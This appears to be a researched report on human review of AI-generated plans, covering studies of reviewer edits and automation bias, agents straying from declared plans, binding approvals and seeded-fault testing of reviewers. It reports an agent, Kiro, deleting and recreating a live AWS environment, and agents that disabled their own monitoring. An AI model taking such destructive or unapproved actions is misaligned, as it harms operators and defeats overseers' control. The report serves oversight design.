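Reviewers who can edit a plan may also damage it. He and colleagues measured this in the study of everyday tasks that produced the comment about "nice" plans. The AI agent wrote a plan for each task, and 121 of the 248 participants could edit it before the agent carried it out. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed AI plans and three with sound ones, and rated every final plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement in full detail. The table gives the average rating for each of the two groups that could edit.

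| Task | Unedited plan | Groups that could edit | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | Better |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | None |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | Worse |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | Worse |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | Worse |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | Worse |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 and 3.7 | Worse |

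Editing helped only with the currency exchange, whose plan put two transactions in one step. A tutorial had taught participants to split such steps, but the agent completed both transactions for only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan.

The scale exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a plan rated 5 can only get worse. But the credit card and repair plans had room to improve and did not. Since a sound plan can lose at most four points, the averages imply that participants spoiled at least 4% of the sound plans in every group, and at least 16% in the worst group, even after allowing for rounding.

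Harmful edits at that rate could easily outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty and reviewers repair 63% of those, or about 32. If they also spoil 4% of the 950 sound plans, they create 38 new faulty ones. Some of the damage in the experiment was probably minor, such as a missing detail, and fewer steps later went wrong than the ratings might suggest. Across all six tasks, letting people edit plans did not significantly change how often the agent produced the correct result.

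Most participants also trusted the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit, between 79% and 97% said a flawed plan would lead to the correct outcome, depending on the task and group. Reviewers who think a faulty plan is fine have no reason to repair it. Some participants also rewrote plans that needed no changes.

These results come from members of the public using an unfamiliar editing tool in a simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often a physicist or a rover planner would spoil a plan. The AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was also old. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 plans from each of several models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and 16 unreadable ones, while the newer GPT-5-mini wrote only five faulty ones. With newer planners, review has fewer faults to catch, so harmful edits matter more by comparison.

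Experts also make harmful edits. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that interviewed actors playing patients, then drafted a diagnosis and a management plan. Primary care physicians with at least five years' experience could edit the draft before approving it. Across 60 cases, their edits made the diagnosis worse in 13, improved it in four and left it about the same in 43.

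The effect was weaker for the management plans, which are closer to the plans discussed here. The physicians were also working in an unfamiliar way, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Still, these were experienced doctors who had supervised other clinicians, and overall their edits made the diagnoses worse.

Other experts have improved an AI's draft, but the result was not always better than their unaided work. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to contour scans of 15 patients by hand and later to correct AI-drawn contours of the same patients. Their corrections brought the AI's contours closer to those a panel of three experts had agreed on. But for the target and the rectum,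 the corrected contours were generally no more accurate than the oncologists' hand-drawn ones. The researchers suggest that automation bias may have limited the corrections.

The two oncologists agreed with each other much more when they started from the AI's contours, although accuracy hardly changed. The average overlap between their outlines of the target rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. An organisation that judged its reviewers by how often they agreed would call this a large improvement, but when two reviewers start from the same draft, their agreement may come partly from the draft.

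### A review procedure

These results suggest a five-step procedure. The details below use the radiotherapy margin as an example, but the steps apply to most plans.

1. Start from the original request. The reviewer should get it from the person who made it, or from a record that predates the AI system's involvement. For a radiotherapy plan, that means the doctor's prescription. The reviewer compares it first with what someone entered into the planning software and then with the plan. If a value is unusual, the reviewer asks whether it is deliberate. If the request is missing, the reviewer should return the plan, since nobody can tell whether it is the right one.

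2. Recompute the few quantities that could do the most harm if they were wrong. The calculation should use the original inputs and, where possible, a different tool from the one that made the plan. The reviewer also needs to know in advance how large a difference matters. With a tolerance of one millimetre, a reviewer could miss the wrong margin at the back of the prostate but should find it on the other sides. The dose calculation should use a target with the prescribed margin, not the one in the plan. It is worth trying any such check on sound plans first, because one that flags 14 out of 16 of them is no use.

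3. Use a short checklist for what remains. It should cover serious faults that the planner or its users are known to make and that the reviewer is competent to judge. Software can handle the rest. An item such as "margin prescribed: __ mm; margin in plan: __ mm" is probably better than "margin correct?", because the reviewer cannot fill it in without looking. If the reviewer raises a concern, the software should block approval until someone has resolved it. That might have stopped the distracted therapist from approving the faulty scans.

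4. Give a reason for every edit. The reviewer names the fault, points to the evidence for it, and says what the edit should change. "I would have done it differently" is not enough. A reviewer who has found a fault but is not confident of repairing it should send the plan back with an explanation.

5. Recheck the plan after editing. Every automated check and every calculation from step 2 has to cover the version that people will carry out. The reviewer should also compare the results with those of the original draft, which must stay available in case the edit made things worse. If a mistake could do severe harm, someone else should check the edit, since the person who made it already believes that it is right.

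Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. The first three steps have the most support, because they address failures that researchers observed directly. The studies of editing show that harmful edits happen, but not that written reasons and a second check would prevent them. An organisation could test the procedure by giving it to some reviewers and the usual instructions to others, then having both groups review a mixture of faulty and sound plans. It should count the sound plans that reviewers spoil or wrongly reject as well as the faults they catch.

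The procedure also takes time, so it makes sense to prevent the faults that are hardest to check for. When Court and colleagues discussed remedies with the physicists in their study, the group ranked default margins for each institution first, because users would then rarely need to type a margin. The group's second choice was a warning, shown when a user changes the default, that later reviewers are unlikely to catch a mistake. Checklists, verification software, training and user guides ranked lower. The developers are adding the default margins and the warning to the RPA, but have not yet measured how many errors either prevents.

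## Keeping execution within the approved plan

A review protects only the work that follows the reviewed plan. Suppose, as before, that 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty and the signer catches 63% of them. If the AI agent carrying out the plans also departs harmfully from 3% of the 1,000, about 48 jobs go wrong. Better reviewing could prevent fewer than 20 of those.

Approval can fail to cover the work in three ways:

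- The agent departs from the plan by skipping, reordering or adding steps.
- Conditions change after approval. An agent could follow an approved flight route exactly and still fly into danger because two storms have since merged.
- The plan is too vague to exclude a harmful step. "Fix the billing service" doesn't rule out deleting the service and building it again.

Software can block many departures from the approved plan, and a check just before execution can reveal many changes in conditions. Software cannot enforce unwritten limits, so a vague plan has to go back to its author.

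### How often agents follow their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model wrote a plan for a task, then worked through the task one action at a time. The plan was in the model's instructions, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

A rule-based program then compared the actions with the plan. A run passed only if every step the program could check took place in the planned order. Extra actions between the steps did not make a run fail.

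| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| 1,341 tasks on websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| 500 software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 204 tasks on websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The WebArena figures are less certain than the others, because the paper's text gives a range of 66% to 69%, which doesn't match its table.

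The models were much less likely to keep to longer plans. On Mind2Web, they kept to 62% to 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, but only 4% to 11% of those with more than ten. Much of this decline would occur even if agents were equally reliable at every step. An agent with an 85% chance of following each step would complete a three-step plan as written 61% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time.

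These figures don't measure how often agents take unauthorised actions. An agent that completed every step would have passed even if it also deleted an unrelated folder, and skipping a pointless step would have counted as a failure. Larger models may also follow plans more closely.

It was also hard to tell whether an agent had followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two agreed with each other. If two careful readers cannot tell from the record whether an agent followed a plan, the plan was probably too vague to sign.

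Agents also depart from plans that people give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents, using four mostly older models, tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. When the researchers removed the instruction to reproduce the bug, two of the models often reproduced it anyway. That was harmless, but it shows that leaving a step out of a plan does not reliably stop an agent from taking it. If a step would be dangerous, the plan should explicitly prohibit it, and something other than the agent should enforce the prohibition.

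Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but only one model followed the plan noticeably more closely, so reminders can't replace enforcement.

Some departures from a plan are improvements. Liu and colleagues found that agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. When the agents did have a plan, it had often led them to write a faulty test and get stuck on it. The researchers suspect that the models may have remembered some of the fixes from training. Either way, an agent with a good reason to depart from an approved plan can stop and propose a new version.

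Holding agents to a fixed plan does not always make them less successful. Oota and colleagues also ran the tasks with software that made the agent follow its original plan in order, without replanning. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and task set, the agent did at least as well this way as when it was left free. The clearest exception was DeepSeek on WebArena, where the success rate fell from 47% to 37%.

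But agents often ran out of their allotted actions before finishing the plan. The two models with published figures completed every step in only about 1% of the software problems. A half-finished plan can leave a live system in a state that nobody approved, so the signer also needs to know where the work can safely stop.

### The Kiro interruption

In December 2025 an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relied on four unnamed sources. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

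Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* greatly overstates the event, on either account, by saying that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours".

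The two explanations are largely compatible, since the agent may have chosen a drastic step that the access settings should have blocked. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to the newspaper, the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and nobody else had to approve the changes. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, The Decoder reports.

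None of these accounts describes exactly what the engineers asked Kiro to do. Deleting the environment was arguably within their instructions if they told it to solve a problem however it thought best, but it departed from the plan if they had agreed on a list of smaller changes. By default, Kiro asks for permission before each action, so either someone approved the deletion or the settings let Kiro proceed without asking.

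In any of these cases, an account without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which gives a second person a chance to notice excessive permissions. Amazon also reportedly began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on such changes in March 2026, though it denies this. That sign-off would not by itself have narrowed the account's permissions.

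Such limits matter even when instructions seem harmless. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do things nobody had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Making an approval binding

The agent should have its own account with only the permissions the plan needs, and it should lose those permissions when the work ends. If it borrows an engineer's account, it can do whatever that engineer can do. The engineer may already have too much access. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in live systems.

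Approval also has to apply to an exact version of the plan. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for changing cloud systems, can save a plan as a file for someone to inspect. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying that file makes only the changes listed in it, and nobody can add planning options at that point because the file already contains the final decisions.

Ordinary code review needs a similar rule. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that a developer could otherwise get one version approved and then submit another. It recommends a setting that cancels the approval whenever someone adds new code.

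An unchanged plan may still be out of date. Terraform gives each recorded state of a system a serial number and stores the current number in the plan. As a forum answer in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains, Terraform rejects the plan if the number has changed by the time someone applies it. But this check compares Terraform's own records, so it can miss manual changes made outside Terraform.

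GitHub, a widely used site for sharing and reviewing code, has a similar check. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), an approval becomes stale if the shared code on which a change is based is updated after the review. GitHub usually keeps the approval if the update brings in nothing new. That exception is sensible, because signers who must keep renewing approvals for no good reason will probably stop reading what they sign.

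An expiry time on an approval helps with changes that no automatic check covers. Permits for dangerous work have long had one. Under the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a permit to enter a confined space on a construction site may last no longer than the job requires. If a prohibited condition arises, the supervisor must suspend or cancel the permit and fully reassess the space before anyone goes back in. For AI plans, the expiry time should depend on how quickly the relevant conditions change. A flight route may need another review within the hour, while a plan for a rarely used archive could remain sound for weeks.

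Stop conditions work best when they rely on measurements that software outside the agent can take, such as an error rate or a count of changed records, because an agent trying to finish its task is a poor judge of whether to stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it would have been while the Perseverance rover was driving clear of the Ingenuity helicopter beneath it. A plan therefore needs to specify the points where it is safe to stop and what to do if something goes wrong between them.

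Carrying out a small part of the plan first limits the damage from a fault, provided the fault shows up quickly and someone looks for it. A way to undo the work also helps, but the organisation has to test it before the work starts and know how long it remains available. For example, if staff delete a backup after a week, they cannot use it to undo a mistake they notice a month later.

A change to the steps, the systems affected, the permissions or the accepted risks needs a new signature. So does continuing after the approval expires, or restarting after a stop that nobody can explain. Nobody should need a new signature to stop the work or to undo it by a method already in the plan. Retries can also go ahead without one if the plan allows them and sets a limit. If the rules are much stricter than this, authors may write vaguer plans so they rarely need a new signature.

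Written rules alone are not enough to keep work within an approved plan, even when people do the work. *Permit to Work Systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists common failures of safety permits, including workers not keeping to a permit's terms, unauthorised staff performing permit duties, and people failing to hand equipment back in a safe condition. Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work* describes a hand-back that both parties sign when the work is complete. A similar step would be useful for AI plans because someone could then compare what the agent did with what the signer approved.

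### An approval record for a database change

Suppose an online shop wants to delete abandoned shopping baskets from its live database. An AI system writes a script that selects every basket with no recorded use since 1 December 2024. The script finds 2.4 million of them among 60 million baskets. The approval record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Script version 7, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file |
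| Expected conditions | The database layout is unchanged since the review; about 2.4 million baskets match |
| Permissions | The agent's temporary account can start, pause and stop this script, and nothing else |
| Excluded | Deleting or altering whole tables; touching orders or customer details; changing backups or logs |
| Stages | Copy all matching baskets to an archive; delete 1,000; wait for the duty engineer to inspect them; delete the rest in batches of 10,000 |
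| Stop conditions | The number of matches differs from 2.4 million by more than 1%; the archive is incomplete; more than 0.5% of checkouts fail |
| Safe stopping points | After the archive copy and after each batch |
| Way back | Restore the baskets from the archive, which took 40 minutes in Monday's test; the archive lasts 30 days |
| Valid | Tuesday, 02:00 to 05:00, for one run |
| Fresh signature | For any change to the script, permissions or time, or to restart after an unexplained stop |
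| Risk accepted | Some returning customers may find an old basket empty until staff restore it |
| Approval | The signer's name and the time; the duty engineer's acceptance of the conditions |
| Hand-back | Baskets copied and deleted, any stops, and confirmation that the temporary account is closed |

Restricting the agent to one script matters because database permissions often apply to whole tables. An account that can delete old baskets directly may also be able to delete new ones. The script sets the date limit and batch size, and the agent can run it but not edit it. If each batch takes 30 seconds, the 240 batches after the trial take two hours, which leaves an hour for the copy and the inspection.

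Suppose the script finds 2.61 million matching baskets on Tuesday. Because that is almost 9% more than expected, the run stops before it deletes anything. The agent can't decide whether the cause is harmless, though it may be. The duty engineer finds out what changed, and the signer approves a new count or returns the plan.

These controls would not catch a mistake in the selection rule. If the shop's mobile app never updates the date a customer last used a basket, the script will treat some active baskets as abandoned. The count would still match, because the expected figure came from the same rule, and the script would delete those active baskets while following the approved plan.

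The inspection after the first 1,000 deletions is the best chance to notice that the script is deleting baskets still in use. If 5% of the matching baskets are in use, a random batch of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, and an engineer who compares the batch with the app's own records should find some. If the script starts with the oldest baskets, the first 1,000 may include none, so the trial batch should be a random sample.

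## Telling whether the review has become a formality

The first time an engineer inspects 1,000 deleted shopping baskets, they will probably look closely. After fifty such jobs without a problem, the same engineer may glance at a few baskets and let the script continue, but the approval record will look the same as it did after the first inspection.

A review can become a formality without anyone deciding to relax it. Faults become rare, reviewers get used to a planner that is usually right, the queue grows, and people who no longer write plans may lose some of the skill they need to judge them.

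### Rare faults

Psychologists have mostly studied rarity through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 images, that is 35 of 500 targets missed at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower rate, so people miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, but are about four times as likely to miss each one.

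Many professionals search for even rarer targets. Only three or four in every 1,000 women who have breast screening in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

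Reviewing a plan takes much longer than searching an image, and a faulty plan has no typical appearance, so the exact figures don't carry over, but the cause of the misses may well be similar. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which could just as easily affect someone on the twelfth page of a treatment plan.

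Becker and colleagues list laboratory experiments in which researchers tried to fix the problem by making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at, or splitting the image in two. None of these got rid of the problem, so a minimum reading time for each plan may not achieve much either. Results for adding a second searcher are mixed.

### Getting used to good advice

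*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system gets worse. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

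The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% on the last ten recordings, all of which the AI got wrong. They gave the same wrong answer as the AI 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those first answers stayed about the same throughout, so the decline came from people abandoning correct judgements. Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block this group did worse than the other, at 52% against 65%. This is evidence against having signers form a view before they see a plan, at least when that view is only a yes or no. Writing down grounds for refusal beforehand would give signers something to test the plan against, but it might not work any better.

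The AI in this experiment collapsed much faster than most real systems would. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with a steadier source of errors. In it, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, by now an old model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and planted errors in the advice they received on three of the cases.

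The physicians with flawed advice chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. But the 76.1% includes the three cases in which their advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice would have been right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, despite the training.

Average accuracy can hide the damage an AI assistant does to people's ability to catch its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that people checking AI answers without help were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people using one assistant and 64.5% for people using another. But where the AI was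 wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. People working alone also did much worse on these items than on the rest, so what misled the AI tended to mislead people too.

Some professionals have resisted bad advice well. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting the AI's error did harm in only 12 of these, by the researchers' strict definition. The test was fairly realistic because the errors were rare and arose naturally. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed the one passage the AI had invented, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. The least experienced physician left it in.

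Confidence may explain some of the difference. Schlicker and colleagues' participants rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, and people who doubt their own judgement probably give it up more easily. Reviewers are also less likely to accept faults they expect. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who see errors that often probably don't assume the next note is fine. The same paper found that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

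### Time pressure and lost practice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI help, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%, while in 29, good advice led an expert to correct a wrong one. Contrary to expectation, experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but under pressure the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Since the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, 7% understates how often experts gave in when it was wrong.

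The effort of refusing a plan can also affect the reviewer's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. If approving a plan takes one click and refusing it takes a page of explanation, tired reviewers will probably approve more plans. Reviewers should still give reasons for a refusal, but a sentence and a link to the evidence may be enough.

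The evidence on lost skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which AI can help doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Differences between the patients or seasons could explain some of the fall.

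*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error allows for a true fall to about 23%, so the two studies may not conflict. The Polish centres were also still using AI on other patients during the later period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped and had time to recover any lost skill.

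Neither study tested planning, but someone who is out of practice at planning would probably find it harder to notice what a plan leaves out, or to take over when the AI system fails.

### Signatures without review

The best-documented case of signing without review concerns insurance claims, which are single decisions rather than plans. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PXDX software flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

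At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Even at one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours. People inside the company could see the pace from a monthly scorecard of how many cases each doctor had handled. One doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases and that manual review would have required hiring many more doctors. The review was therefore a formality from the start, because its designers never expected the signer to read anything.

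Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It added that these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* covers Cigna's later rebuttal and the extra information it published about the process in July 2023.

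The software's list could still have been right in most cases, but a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would rarely have noticed when it was wrong.

### Why the usual measures mislead

An organisation can easily keep several measures of its own reviews. Each has a reassuring explanation and a worrying one.

| What the records show | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
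| Reviewers approve nearly every plan | The plans are good | Nobody reads them |
| Reviews are quick | The reviewers are experienced, or earlier checks did most of the work | The reviewers skim |
| Reviewers edit few plans | The drafts need few changes | The reviewers accept whatever they see |
| Few faults emerge after approval | The review catches them | Nobody looks for them afterwards |
| Two reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts usually agree | Both judge well | Both approve everything |

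If 1% of plans are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and one who signs without reading approves 100%. Even the perfect reviewer would approve 200 plans in a row about 13% of the time, so it can take hundreds of plans to tell the two apart by approval rate alone.

A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so an unused draft didn't necessarily mean anyone had found fault with it.

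Edits can be equally misleading. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies, so many of the edits may only have shortened them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) calls edit distance, a measure of how much text someone changed, superficial. It used software to count errors instead, and found 0.27 per draft in those that clinicians had used, compared with 0.69 in those they had not. The clinicians were evidently choosing the better drafts, but the ones they used still had about one error for every four drafts.

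Review times are most informative when they are impossibly short, as at Cigna. Long review times show little, because a plan can sit open on a screen while the reviewer does something else. Reviewers' own reports are also ambiguous. Clinicians in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted text on average, which could mean that they sensibly concentrated on risky passages or that they had become complacent.

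The number of faults found after approval depends on who looks for them. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, as a letter from a member of Congress, reported by ProPublica, suggested they might, they would expose errors in 4% of all denials but provide no information about the 95% that nobody challenged.

Agreement between reviewers can rise when they stop checking the plans. Suppose 5% of plans are faulty, and two careful reviewers each catch 63% of these and wrongly reject 5% of the sound plans. If they err independently, they will agree on about 89% of plans, while two reviewers who approve everything will agree on all of them.

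None of these measures gives the detection rate, but they are still useful for noticing sudden changes. If the average review time halves in a month, someone should find out why.

### Testing with seeded faults

Seeded faults measure the detection rate directly, because the organisation knows which plans are faulty. Radiotherapy researchers have used them in experiments, and airports use them in daily work. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system required in many countries that inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Security officers who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training.

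To do the same with plans, someone outside the review team copies a plan that experts have thoroughly verified, adds one known fault, and puts the copy in the ordinary queue. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, also recommends keeping a verified reference and introducing one known change. As in the test for new signers, some verified plans should go in without a fault, to show whether reviewers raise false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which used planted errors to test AI reviewers, recommends reporting false alarms alongside detection rates.

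If reviewers catch six of 20 seeded faults, the best estimate of their detection rate is 30%. But the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for small samples, gives a 95% range of 15% to 52%, which narrows slowly as more faults are seeded.

| Seeded faults | Caught | Plausible detection rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 80 | 24 | 21% to 41% |
| 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |

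Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many seeds. But 20 seeds may be enough to reveal a large drop in the share of faults that reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches 63% of faults would catch six or fewer out of 20 only about three times in 1,000. The organisation could decide in advance to investigate whenever reviewers catch eight or fewer. That rule would detect a fall to 30% about 89% of the time, and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the true rate were still 63%.

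These calculations assume that the faults are equally hard to find and that the results are independent. If four reviewers each get five of the 20 seeds, one may catch all five while the other three catch only one in total, and the average would not describe any of them. Measuring detection of severe faults separately also requires enough severe seeds. If only five of the 20 are severe and reviewers miss all five, a detection rate as high as 45% for severe faults is still barely plausible.

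The seeds also have to resemble the faults that matter. Becker and colleagues asked 160 students to search for two rare targets, the letters T and O. Adding seeded targets helped the students find more real ones, but when every seed was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. A clinic that seeds only wrong doses could therefore record an improving score while its reviewers remained just as likely to miss a wrong margin. Real faults that an earlier review missed make good seeds, provided the current reviewers haven't seen them. The seeds need updating when the AI planner changes, because a new model may make different mistakes.

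### Objections to seeding

Small teams can fairly object that seeding takes too much time. If a team reviews 1,000 plans a year at half an hour each, 80 seeded plans would add 40 hours, or 8%, plus the time to prepare them. For a team that reviews 100 plans a year, 80 seeded plans would add 80%. That team could use 20 and accept a less precise estimate, or combine its results with those of similar teams.

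Reviewers may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. It helps to tell them that seeding takes place, though not when, and to give them their own results. Airports attach consequences to individual scores, but this gives people a reason to warn colleagues about a seed or to flag anything doubtful. If the main purpose is to find out whether the review works, management may need only the team's results. A reviewer who finds a real fault may also dismiss it as another test. Telling reviewers immediately when a fault they have flagged was seeded mostly solves this, because a fault that produces no message is real.

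The most serious danger is that someone will carry out a seeded plan. Reviewers who catch 30% of seeded plans would approve 14 out of 20, so the review cannot be the safeguard. The plan should refer to a patient or system that does not exist, and the software that releases plans for execution should block any plan on a protected list of seeds. The two barriers must work independently, and the organisation should test them with a harmless plan first. If it cannot build them, it can run the exercise on a separate training system, although reviewers will then know it is a test and probably try harder.

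Seeding also makes faults more common. If ten of 1,000 real plans are faulty, adding 80 seeded faulty plans raises the share from 1% to about 8%. Reviewers may then catch a larger share of faults than they would without the seeds, so the measured detection rate may no longer apply once seeding stops.

### Remedies

That side effect makes seeding a possible remedy as well as a test. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 students found 68% of rare targets without seeds and 76% with them. Seeding helped them direct their attention to the right items, though they didn't look at more items in each image. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried,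 only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In plan review, more false alarms could mean more harmful edits.

Common suggestions include rotating reviewers, limiting their workload and having them practice without AI, but the evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. If reviewers miss many errors because their attention wanders, shorter review sessions should help. Alternating between reviewing and planning would also give signers some practice at planning. Rotating people between unrelated systems is riskier, because they lose the local knowledge that makes them useful reviewers.

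The simplest way to prevent reviews as fast as Cigna's is to limit each reviewer's workload. A reviewer with four hours a day who needs half an hour per plan can sign eight a day. The ninth has to wait or go to another qualified person, and it must not be approved automatically when a deadline passes. The results from pathology suggest that a limit might reduce the size of errors more than their number.

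To practice without AI, a signer could write one plan in 20 from scratch while the AI system drafts a plan for the same task. A colleague who doesn't know which is which can then compare the two. This takes time, and the Norwegian results suggest that the practice may be unnecessary for some skills, but the comparison also shows how good the signer and the AI system currently are at planning.

The planner also needs checking. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect a failing AI system, because they can monitor many cases at once. Regular tests on tasks with known answers would have exposed the collapse that most participants in their experiment did not notice.

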